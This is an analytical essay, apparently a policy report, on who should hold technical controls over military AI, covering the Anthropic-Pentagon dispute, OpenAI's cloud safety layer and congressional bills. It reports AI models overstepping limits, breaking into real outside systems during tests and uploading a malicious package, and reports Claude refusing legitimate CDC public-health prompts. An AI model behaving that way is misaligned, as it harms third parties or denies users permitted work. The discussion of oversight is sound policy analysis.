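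The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though a person need not approve each shot. The weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt an operator for further instructions. Operators need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off, and the department must be able to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The American military therefore already accepts off-switches on AI weapons, provided its own people control them.

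Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapons need a second approval before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition replacing the research chief. The directive exempts some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden missile or drone attacks. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 text, stressed at its release that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

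This text may change soon, because the June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026, 90 days, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available to outsiders. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved ahead with an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, dates the internal memo to exactly two months after Hegseth proposed the command.

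A week after the President's order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or left less room for human judgment. Horowitz, by then out of government, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

#### Hegseth and the special operations commander

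Some senior officers sound more cautious than Hegseth. Air University reports that in January 2026 he redefined "responsible AI" as truthful AI that the department employs securely and within the law, and added that the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". In May, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, called for a "reality check". Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) quotes him as saying that very few battlefield systems, if any, use true AI in the field and that machines "can’t be held accountable". He said a commander who decides to kill must therefore be confident that the weapon will operate within the law of armed conflict. He also said there will "always be a human in the loop". Task & Purpose saw a tension in his remarks over the ethics and limits of such systems, and the Washington Examiner's *Head of US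 Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) reported his caution alongside the department's push for more AI.

The two men differ mostly in emphasis. A month earlier, Bradley had told lawmakers that his command was integrating AI and autonomy "at every level", according to Nextgov's *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy ‘at every level,’ commander says* (2026). He wants commanders to apply limits themselves, so his position does not support outside technical controls. But his promise of a human in the loop is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows a weapon to choose and attack targets on its own once senior officials have approved the weapon. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS obscured this difference by citing the directive as proof that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

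#### Who enforces the limits

The executive branch applies nearly all of these limits to itself, which makes them hard to rely on. Michael's office, Research and Engineering, is one of the three that must approve a new autonomous weapon before development. Every member of the working group that advises on approvals is a federal employee or a serving member of the armed forces. The department can rewrite the directive, and its second-ranking official can waive the senior review. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth's "any lawful use" order in January implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

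The directive also covers only weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to a language model that sorts intelligence reports or searches records about Americans. On surveillance, the White House memorandum forbids only what is "unauthorized or unlawful". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as lip service.

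Supporters of the no-control view can answer that elected legislators should fix loose rules by writing better ones. Congress has begun to do so. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 includes a section on notification of waivers under the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. A Senate bill that NOTUS described in June would put some of the directive's testing rules into law. It would also bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment.

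This argument is convincing about who should write the limits but less convincing about enforcement, because one more statute may not stop leaders who are willing to give unlawful orders. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails* quotes Horowitz on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. He said that the company did not trust the Pentagon to always use the technology appropriately, and the Pentagon did not trust the company to allow every relevant use. If the company's distrust is justified, the existing limits are not enough, and rewording them will not help much.

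### Deterrence

Deterrence depends on what an enemy expects, so a veto can weaken it even if the holder never uses the veto. Suppose an attacker expects to gain 80 points from an attack and to lose 100 if the defender strikes back, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of that. Its expected loss is 90, so it does not attack. Suppose it also sees a 15 per cent chance that a supplier will withhold software the defender needs to strike back. The expected loss falls to 76.5, and the attack becomes worthwhile.

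Michael has argued along these lines in public. According to an Associated Press story in The Republic, he came to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle to giving swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy, while rivals such as China could do the same. He wanted "a reliable, steady partner".

The example above assumes that the whole response depends on one supplier. If only a tenth of the damage depended on the model, the attacker's expected loss would still be nearly 89, and it would not attack. Buying from several suppliers reduces the dependence further, and the White House memorandum orders agencies to do so. DW reports Amodei as saying that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two bans had not so far hindered the military's adoption of its models. Parnell said that the Pentagon had "no interest" in using AI for either purpose, and a ban on something that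 a force does not plan to do should do little to weaken its deterrence.

However, Parnell's statement is hard to reconcile with Michael's interest in drone swarms and with Hegseth's January memorandum, which demanded models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The appeals court judges quoted that line in April, in the order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, as evidence that the department now considered the banned uses essential. Having several suppliers does not help if they all refuse the same task, and OpenAI reportedly said that it shared Anthropic's red lines. The worry about dependence is therefore reasonable, but it rests on the general logic of deterrence, not on any known case of a supplier's terms emboldening an adversary.

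### Which claim the premises support

The premises about elected authority and responsibility count heavily against letting a company hold technical controls. They count much less against a body that Congress sets up by law, because its members would work within the elected government and could be removed or prosecuted for a bad decision. An ally is harder to judge because its leaders answer to another country's voters, though a government can agree by treaty to share a decision with them.

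The strong claim, that armed forces should accept no outside control, depends more on the other premises. The danger that a lock will fail at the worst moment applies to every outside holder, because a link to a court can fail as easily as a link to a company. But it also applies to locks held by superior officers, which American forces have accepted on their own nuclear weapons. The danger therefore justifies keeping locks off urgent functions, but not rejecting outside locks on everything. The deterrence premise applies to any holder that an enemy expects to refuse permission, and mainly for functions that the force could not replace in a crisis.

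The premise about existing limits would be the best support for the strong claim if it were true, since an outside lock would then have no purpose. But it is the weakest of the five when the danger is an unlawful order from the top, because the people giving the order would control most of the safeguards. The strong claim therefore fails. The weaker claim still holds for locks that a company could close during combat, but it does not rule out limits that a company sets in a contract, because the government is free to refuse the deal.

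Even the weaker claim is stricter than the Pentagon's practice. Its February agreement with OpenAI leaves the company in charge of the filters around the model. If those filters can block a request that a mission depends on, a commercial entity has the capability that the President's memorandum tells agencies to rule out.

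## The case for limits and locks held by the developer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made most of the developer's case in two texts in early 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* argued that democracies should arm themselves with AI but must limit what their own governments do with it. His rule was to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make a democracy more like its autocratic enemies. On 26 February, the day before the Pentagon's deadline, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* defended Anthropic's two bans on the narrower grounds that current models are unreliable and the law is out of date.

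### What the developer knows

A developer trains its model, tests it and sees how it fails when ordinary customers use it. In an email of 15 January, quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He said he was not second-guessing how the department runs its operations.

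Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, like those now used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and said fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. But he argued that today's most capable models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. By his account, Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, and the Pentagon did not accept.

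Nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees supported Amodei's technical claim in a court brief, writing that even the best available systems cannot safely handle lethal targeting on their own (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon*). Their agreement counts for more than another statement from Anthropic would because they work for its competitors. Still, it is expert opinion, and Amodei's statement included no test results to support the claim.

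The developer also knows less about military use than about other uses. The Pentagon runs its own tests of Claude, and Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, so the department may know more than the company about, for example, how well the model sorts radar tracks.

A model's error rate is also not enough to decide whether to use it. Suppose a developer's model picks the wrong target in 2 of every 100 tests. Using it will probably save lives if a tired crew working by hand gets 5 in 100 wrong, but will probably lead to more deaths if the crew gets only 1 in 100 wrong. The developer seldom knows the crew's error rate, and it can't judge what will happen if nobody fires at all. This is a good reason to make developers hand over test results and warnings before the military deploys a model, but a weak reason to give them the final decision. The Pentagon's directive already requires realistic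 testing of autonomous weapons, so officials could readily use those warnings in that testing.

A limit justified by a model's unreliability should also end once the model is reliable. Models have improved quickly since February, but Amodei's statement gave no error rate at which Anthropic would lift its ban. Anthropic also had a moral reason for the limits, telling the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Without an agreed test of reliability, the military cannot tell when the technical reason no longer applies and only the moral one remains.

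### Models that treated real systems as a simulation

The reliability argument gained better evidence in September 2026, when Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The assessment covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

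An autonomous weapon would need the kind of judgment that failed here. A model that attacks live systems because its instructions call them a simulation might also attack a real village if it mistakes the attack for an exercise. The evidence is indirect, since breaking into computers is a different task from choosing targets. The model's instructions were also false, and a soldier given false instructions might make a serious mistake too.

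The incidents are weaker evidence that the developer should hold a lock, because Anthropic knew these models better than any customer did and the break-ins happened anyway. The incidents do support having someone close to the system who can stop it quickly, but that person could just as well be a military officer.

### Surveillance and the gap in the law

Amodei's argument about surveillance applies even if the model makes no mistakes. In his February statement he pointed out that the American government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of each person's life, across the whole population. In January he gave the example of the government recording every conversation in public places, which would probably be constitutional. Until recently nobody could have sorted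 through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

The labour a task required used to limit what governments could do. If an analyst needs one working day to piece together a person's life from purchased records, covering 300 million people would take more than a million analysts a full year. That was impractical, so legislatures didn't have to forbid it. An "any lawful use" term therefore permits some uses that lawmakers never considered, and a more reliable model makes those uses easier.

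This argument is stronger than the one about weapons, but it first supports action by Congress. Amodei agrees, and has said he would support new civil liberties legislation or perhaps a constitutional amendment. The Google and OpenAI employees defended developers' limits as a stopgap. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* quotes their view that, without public law, developers' contractual and technological requirements are "a vital safeguard against their catastrophic misuse".

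It is hard to know when a stopgap should end. Amodei notes that members of both parties in Congress oppose the government's purchases of personal data. If Congress debates a ban and votes it down, a company that keeps its own ban is disagreeing with the legislature rather than filling a gap in the law. It may act on that disagreement as a seller, but it can hardly justify doing so through a lock on a government system.

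### Refusing a sale and keeping a key

The developer's case also relies on a seller's freedom to decline a sale. Lima-Strong and Hendrix report that several free speech groups, including the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and the Cato Institute, gave this freedom a constitutional basis. The groups argued that Anthropic's choices about what Claude produces are expression, so forcing the company to change them would be compelled speech. If courts accepted this argument, it would protect a model's trained refusals as well as contract terms. Judge Lin sided with Anthropic on retaliation but did not rule on its broader speech arguments.

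But a buyer who is refused can go elsewhere, while a lock takes effect after the sale. A builder may turn down a job, but that does not entitle the builder to keep a key to the house. The freedom to decline therefore supports contract limits and a developer's refusal to train a model for a certain task, but not a power that the developer can use later at its own discretion.

### Thieves and rogue users

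A lock could also protect against use by people whom both the developer and the Pentagon want to keep out. An enemy who captures a drone with a model on board may be able to copy the weights. If the model needed fresh permission from the developer to run, the enemy could not use the copy without removing the lock.

Amodei's January essay contains an argument about rogue users that could support a developer-held lock, though he did not use it that way. A drone army might need only a handful of operators, while a human army needs many soldiers, and his main fear is too few "fingers on the button". If the operators needed the developer's permission, one more party would have to agree before they could use the drones.

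Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that more powerful AI may need direct and immediate oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. He also listed AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, though he said that they lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". He wants the public to watch these companies, and their ties to the government, carefully. His concern about AI companies is one of the better arguments against letting a company like his hold the lock. Protection against thieves doesn't require the developer either, because the military's own security staff could hold that key.

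### Three strengths of developer control

People who defend "limits" by developers may want developers to have very different amounts of power. The weakest kind of limit is a contractual one. Anthropic defended such limits in 2026 while denying that it had any way to switch Claude off on the Pentagon's networks.

A stronger version builds safeguards into the model or the service around it. Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to behave well, and separate safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. OpenAI defends this approach for military work as better than relying on contract terms. The employees' brief also supports it, since it refers to technological requirements as well as contractual ones.

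The strongest form of developer control is a lock that only the developer can open. No company in the dispute publicly asked for one. Emil Michael complained about phoning to request exceptions, but that arrangement would not have been such a lock.

The Pentagon demands the opposite from other suppliers. Under Hegseth's January order, Google and xAI must accept the "any lawful use" term to sell it AI services.

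### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording and tried to protect three limits by technical means: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behaviour. On 28 February OpenAI claimed its deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

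OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safety layer around its cloud-hosted model. That layer includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into types such as permitted and prohibited. OpenAI does not supply a version of the model without safety training. Its engineers with security clearances help the government use the model, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". The Pentagon seems to have accepted these terms willingly. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the department wanted technical safeguards too.

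It is less clear what OpenAI can stop. The company says the arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, but that does not necessarily let it block a violation. A classifier could reject a prohibited request, but OpenAI has not explained whether it would do so during an operation, or who would prevail if the department considered a blocked request lawful. A classifier may also be unable to tell whether an instruction to match phone locations with names concerns foreign suspects or American protesters.

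The contract's limits on weapons add little to rules the Pentagon already had. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the department could not gain anything by loosening them later. The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence about testing gives the date of the 2023 directive, but the clause on human control has no date. This could matter because the President ordered a revision of the directive in June.

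OpenAI relies more on keeping its model in the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the weapon itself, which the deal does not provide. A drone does need one if it must keep fighting after it loses contact, but a model in a data centre could direct drones by radio for as long as the link lasted. In his January essay, Amodei imagined a swarm in which AI on board controls each drone and a more powerful AI coordinates them all. In such a swarm, only the AI on board the drones would have to run outside the cloud.

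### The "safety theater" charge and the March amendment

Amodei attacked the deal in an internal memorandum dated 27 February, which the news site The Information published in early March. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes him as calling the deal's safety layer "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the department said about it "straight up lies". On 28 February, OpenAI wrote that other laboratories had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies.

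Both companies' positions had merit. Anthropic held out for stricter terms that it could not enforce, while OpenAI accepted looser terms and kept some ability to check compliance. "Theater" is a fair description of the clause on weapons, but it seems too harsh for the cloud arrangement, which gives OpenAI a view of military use that Anthropic did not have.

OpenAI soon strengthened its terms on surveillance. The original contract prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment that bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment covers the use of purchased personal data, the example Amodei had given. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

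The Pentagon thus gave OpenAI a written limit close to one of Anthropic's two, and Hegseth signed Anthropic's designation the next day. It is hard to believe, then, that the department found the limit itself intolerable. One important difference is that OpenAI's wording bans only intentional surveillance, whereas Anthropic had worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

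### When safeguards block legitimate work

Unlike contract terms, built-in safeguards can stop work that everybody wants done. The best-documented case is Claude's refusal of some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Judge Lin did not describe the prompts, but such refusals can happen because a public health agency may have to ask the same questions as somebody who wants to use a dangerous pathogen as a weapon, such as how it spreads.

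Anthropic did not fix the problem instantly. An email from the contract negotiations that winter described it as "almost resolved". The government repeatedly cited the episode in court as a reason for losing trust. But nothing in the record suggests that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

The CDC was using a product designed for the general public, and a model tailored to its work might have avoided the trouble. This is a good reason to let a military customer test safeguards on realistic tasks and have them adjusted before it relies on the model. But no test will find every wrongful refusal. The CDC could wait for its supplier to make changes, but a unit under attack could not, so it would need either a safeguard that its own officers could override or another tool.

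### What Anthropic's supporters told the courts

Retired military leaders supported Anthropic in court, which might suggest that armed forces would tolerate control by a developer. According to Newsday, the 22 included former secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy. They argued that civilian leaders were misusing national security powers to punish a company that had displeased them. They also warned that designating Anthropic a risk could damage the partnerships through which troops get new technology. In their April appeals brief, they added that the designation undermined the military's adherence to the rule of law, according to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026).

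These are arguments against punishing a supplier. An officer could agree with all of them and still want the military to keep every key, so the brief is poor evidence that armed forces would accept a developer's lock.

The laboratory employees came closer to defending developer control. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reports that more than 30 of them, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had signed a brief by 10 March. They said that the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the contract and found another supplier. MLex's *OpenAI, Google employees support Anthropic's AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that employees of the two companies told the appeals court in April that the technical concerns behind the red lines were legitimate.

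A coalition of rights groups, including Access Now and the Center for Constitutional Rights, supported neither side. They argued that the Pentagon's use of Claude was already illegal because it left people too little time to judge whether the targets Claude selected were lawful. Whether or not they are right about the law, they identified a danger that Anthropic's two bans did not address. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not apply when a person approves each strike, even if that person approves one every minute or two.

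A company that sets the limits also decides which dangers they leave out, and people who disagree have no vote. The employees' argument allows for this, since they defended developers' requirements as a substitute for public law, not as something better.

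## The case for a lock held by another public authority

If developers' limits only stand in for missing law, the obvious remedy is to write that law. Emil Michael appealed to the principle that limits should come from law when, as Lawfare quotes him, he called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" and refused to let one company set policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". But Congress had passed very little, and in March, DefenseScoop (2026) described a "policy vacuum" in which military AI depended mostly on general Pentagon guidance.

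Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, accepts that a company may refuse to sell, but says nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose the plane's missions. He asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine a different president in 2029 whose supplier, such as xAI, refuses to support civil rights enforcement. He argues that only legislation survives a change of supplier or president. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, reached the same conclusion six days later.

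Writing rules is different from holding a key, though. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could decide what companies must, or must not, build into AI systems they sell to the government. Such a law could require a lock and name its holder, but he does not propose this, and few advocates of public rules do. The third answer therefore has to be pieced together from proposals made for other purposes.

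### The candidates

The nearest candidate to hold the lock is the civilian leadership above the unit that uses the model. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, argue that Britain's defence ministry should take a stronger role by working out what the law requires and telling industry early and in detail. The law of armed conflict binds the state, but a company has no duty to make its products comply, so it may spend years on a system that the ministry then has to redesign at great expense or use at the risk of breaking the law. The ministry's main guidance on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions and three on legal ones.

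This is a good argument for having the ministry rather than the supplier set the requirements. But the ministry also commands the forces that use the system. If the ministry held a lock, it could stop a unit that disobeyed orders, but not a minister who gave unlawful ones.

A legislature is further from the chain of command. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress ban AI by default in a list of "Protected Use Cases". His candidates include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and military deployments inside the United States. To use AI for one of these, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. Congress would then negotiate changes and pass an ordinary law approving that one deployment. It could set an expiry date or make the approval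 end if any required safeguard is broken. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe bases his proposal on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. He argues that if a few AI systems come to do the work of a whole department, their design will matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head. He proposes a legal ban rather than a technical control, but the two would work well together, since chips that need a periodic licence could stop working when the approval expired.

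A court could hold a lock on surveillance. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, investigators already need a special court's approval to wiretap suspected foreign agents in the United States. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise the wiretap first and apply to the court within seven days. A judge would be much less suited to holding a lock on weapons, because courts are used to weighing evidence about a named suspect, not the military value of a target such as a bridge.

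An ally could also hold a lock, as the Americans and British each did on the Thor missiles, or several bodies could share one.

### When civilians kept the bomb

The United States once gave a civilian agency custody of its nuclear weapons, which is a stronger form of control than a lock. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilian commissioners, and the commission held the weapons from January 1947. The armed forces planned for their use and trained crews to deliver them, but did not own the stockpile.

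The military disliked civilian custody from the start. In 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to transfer the bombs to the military. The armed forces argued that a handover at the start of a war would waste time, and that crews needed to know the weapons they might have to use. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, answered that the bomb was unlike other weapons and that civilian custody was part of civilian control over it. Truman sided with Lilienthal.

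The Korean War shifted custody toward the military. In April 1951, Truman transferred nine complete bombs to the Air Force. The transfers became much larger under President Eisenhower, as the armed forces spread weapons among overseas bases, ships and bomber fields so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. By the end of the 1950s the military held most of the stockpile, and the commission gave up its last finished weapons in the 1960s.

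The design of the weapons had also changed. Early bombs had a nuclear core in a separate capsule, which a civilian custodian could keep in a vault while the Air Force held the rest. In the late 1950s, weapons arrived with the nuclear material sealed inside, so anyone with the casing had a complete bomb. A civilian agency that hosted an AI model on its own servers would be like the custodian with the capsule. Once the armed forces had the weights on their own network, or on a drone, the agency would need another way to control the model.

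The commission's custody of the bomb kept the military from using it without the president. The commission never had a veto over the president, because the 1946 act let him order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he judged that national defence required it. Presidents chose to give up the protection of separate custody in exchange for readiness, so this history does not prove that civilian control gives way under pressure. The lesson for AI is that separate custody is hard to keep once a force needs a system at short notice and in many places.

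### Four tests of a legitimate holder

A lock-holder needs more than public status to be legitimate. Writing on civilian control of the military supports four tests: the holder should have legal authority, have the user's informed consent, be answerable for harm caused by its refusals, and follow rules set in advance.

A lock overrides people whom voters have put in charge of force, so the legal authority to hold it should also come from voters, through a statute or a treaty. Rudesill's *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* gives a reason to prefer a statute to an executive order: a president can waive rules that presidents impose on themselves.

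The informed consent that counts is the government's, because civilian control gives officers a right to advise and a duty to obey, not a right to reject terms. The government should give that consent only after officers have explained how the lock would hamper them. To do so, officers need to know which functions it covers, who holds it and what happens when the link fails. A force that discovers a lock in the middle of an operation has every reason to look for the work-arounds that Peter Feaver described to the Senate. A leader who plans to give unlawful orders would not consent to a lock against them, but an earlier government can consent by passing a law that binds its successors until they can get it repealed.

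In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver argues that elected civilians have a right to be wrong about military matters. This right is tolerable because voters can remove them. A lock-holder that refuses permission may also be wrong, so somebody must be able to demand its reasons and remove it from the role. Without such a review, refusing would often be safer for the holder, because a strike that kills the wrong people leaves evidence, while it is easy to dispute whether a blocked strike would have saved lives.

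Fixed rules let commanders know what to plan for and make it harder for the lock's holder to bargain during a campaign. The party under the lock should not be able to change the rules alone either. Rozenshtein raised the worry that it could, about OpenAI's contract, on a Lawfare podcast in March.

But rules can't settle every case in advance. Sari and Evans point out that much of the law of armed conflict is deliberately open-ended. An attacker, for example, must give civilians effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and no list could cover all the circumstances. O'Keefe makes much the same point about the design of AI systems. A person would therefore still have to judge the facts, and the fourth test should require only fixed grounds for refusal, a deadline for the answer and a default if no answer comes.

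| Holder | Authority in law | User's informed consent | Answerability for refusing | Rules fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Weak: a contract, unless a statute appoints it | Possible, if it discloses the lock before the sale | Weak: it answers to shareholders and perhaps pays damages | Possible, but not if it can grant exceptions at will |
| Civilian agency | Strong, if a statute creates it | Strong, if officers advise on the design | Strong: Congress can question its head and the president may dismiss them | Strong, if the statute lists the grounds |
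| Ally | Strong, if a treaty provides for it | Strong: the government signs the treaty | Weak: it answers to another country's voters | Mixed: a treaty can fix the procedure but seldom the ally's reasons |
| Joint body | Strong, if a statute or treaty names its members | Strong, if the user's government agrees to the membership | Mixed: members can blame one another | Possible, but it also needs a voting rule and a plan for absent members |

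A company could fix its weakness in the first column if Congress appointed it to operate a lock under public rules. It would then be a contractor for the public, and the developer's own judgment would no longer decide how the lock is used. The civilian agency does best in the table, but the table covers only legitimacy. An agency can pass all four tests and still be too slow, or too timid to refuse a president.

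### A second vote on nuclear launch

Proposals to change how the United States would launch nuclear weapons face both problems. As Rudesill describes the current system, the president can order a nuclear attack at any time, without anyone else's authorisation or vote. The system suits the danger it was designed for, an enemy attack that leaves only minutes to respond. It offers little protection against a rogue president who orders a strike without justification, or a hasty one who bypasses advisers.

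Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General should have to confirm a launch order and its legality. Bills introduced in 2017 by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu went further and would forbid the president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Rudesill prefers a law about process that would require the president, if no enemy nuclear attack were imminent, to use the available time to consider other options with the relevant officials. He argues that Congress already regulates the process for covert action and intelligence surveillance, and that the rules for both still allow urgent action.

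The main objection is that adding lock holders slows action, which could weaken deterrence. All three proposals that concern first use or non-imminent threats try to avoid this by exempting responses to an attack. The exemption is only as reliable as the judgment that an attack is under way, and a president who wanted to avoid the second vote could claim that one was. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants to keep AI out of the launch decision, but her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) leaves that decision "solely with the Commander in Chief".

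For most military AI, delay would build up over many small decisions. If a second holder reviewed targets one at a time and spent ten minutes on each, it could approve 144 a day. American forces reportedly attacked 1,000 on the first day of the war with Iran. A commander would consider that delay crippling, but a critic of the campaign would say the lock is meant to slow the attacks.

The strike on the girls' school in that war gives the critic some support. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes more recent reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about the outdated intelligence. A lock holder who had access to those warnings and was not responsible for the pace of the campaign might have stopped the strike. The case is suggestive at most, because the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation and nobody had publicly attributed the mistake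 to AI. It supports a second review of targets near schools and hospitals much more strongly than it supports requiring a second approval for every target.

### Would a public holder refuse a president?

A public holder may answer to the same president whose orders it is supposed to check. The Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General both serve at the president's pleasure, so a president could keep dismissing them until a replacement agreed. An independent agency is better protected, but perhaps only slightly. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the bureau's single director from dismissal at will. An agency with a veto over military operations would probably find it even harder to defend its independence in court.

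Rudesill concedes that nothing guarantees the American system could stop a committed rogue president. He claims only that his law would give the people who control the weapons new grounds to resist an illegal order. The benefit is modest, but it matters more as AI replaces soldiers and officials who might have refused such an order. Even a lock holder whom the president can dismiss would put a person back into the process, and dismissing that person takes time and attracts attention.

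The Constitution makes it difficult for Congress to avoid the problem by keeping the key itself. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision, because Congress has to act by passing a bill and presenting it to the president. Three years later, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, the court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions. A congressional office that issued daily licences for military chips would probably be unconstitutional for that reason. O'Keefe's scheme avoids both problems because each approval is an ordinary law.

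#### Knowledge

A more practical worry is that the authority holding the lock might not understand the technology. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the laboratories that designed the bombs, and it knew the weapons better than the armed forces did. Today the equivalent knowledge of AI is mostly inside private companies. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the Pentagon's independent testing office is shrinking. The Arms Control Association reports that the 2027 budget request would cut that office by two-thirds, just as a Senate bill would give it the job of testing AI weapons.

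O'Keefe would create a Congressional AI Research Office with a permanent staff of experts, secure computers and clearances for classified systems. Each party would have its own staff, so that members would have advisers they trust. The office would still rely heavily on tests by outsiders and the executive branch, and would need enough skill to see when those tests were poor. That seems achievable for a body that approves a few systems a year, but judging individual operations would be much harder because it requires current intelligence as well as knowledge of the model.

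### What Congress did in 2026

The bills that senators introduced in 2026 show how far legislators were willing to go. The first, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act of 17 March, would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to spy on Americans or to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). The Secretary of Defense could waive the last ban in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon made no more errors than a trained human operator doing similar work, a kind of measurable standard that Anthropic's ban lacked.

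Other bills would limit military AI in different ways, as Just Security's comparison shows. Senator Adam Schiff would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Senator Mark Kelly would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would bar most fully autonomous weapons. A bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed comes closest to an outside veto. It would exempt certain weapons from some reviews if the Secretary judged them safer than the alternatives, humans supervised them continuously, and Congress was notified and did not object. After *Chadha*, an objection might not bind the department unless it was enacted as law.

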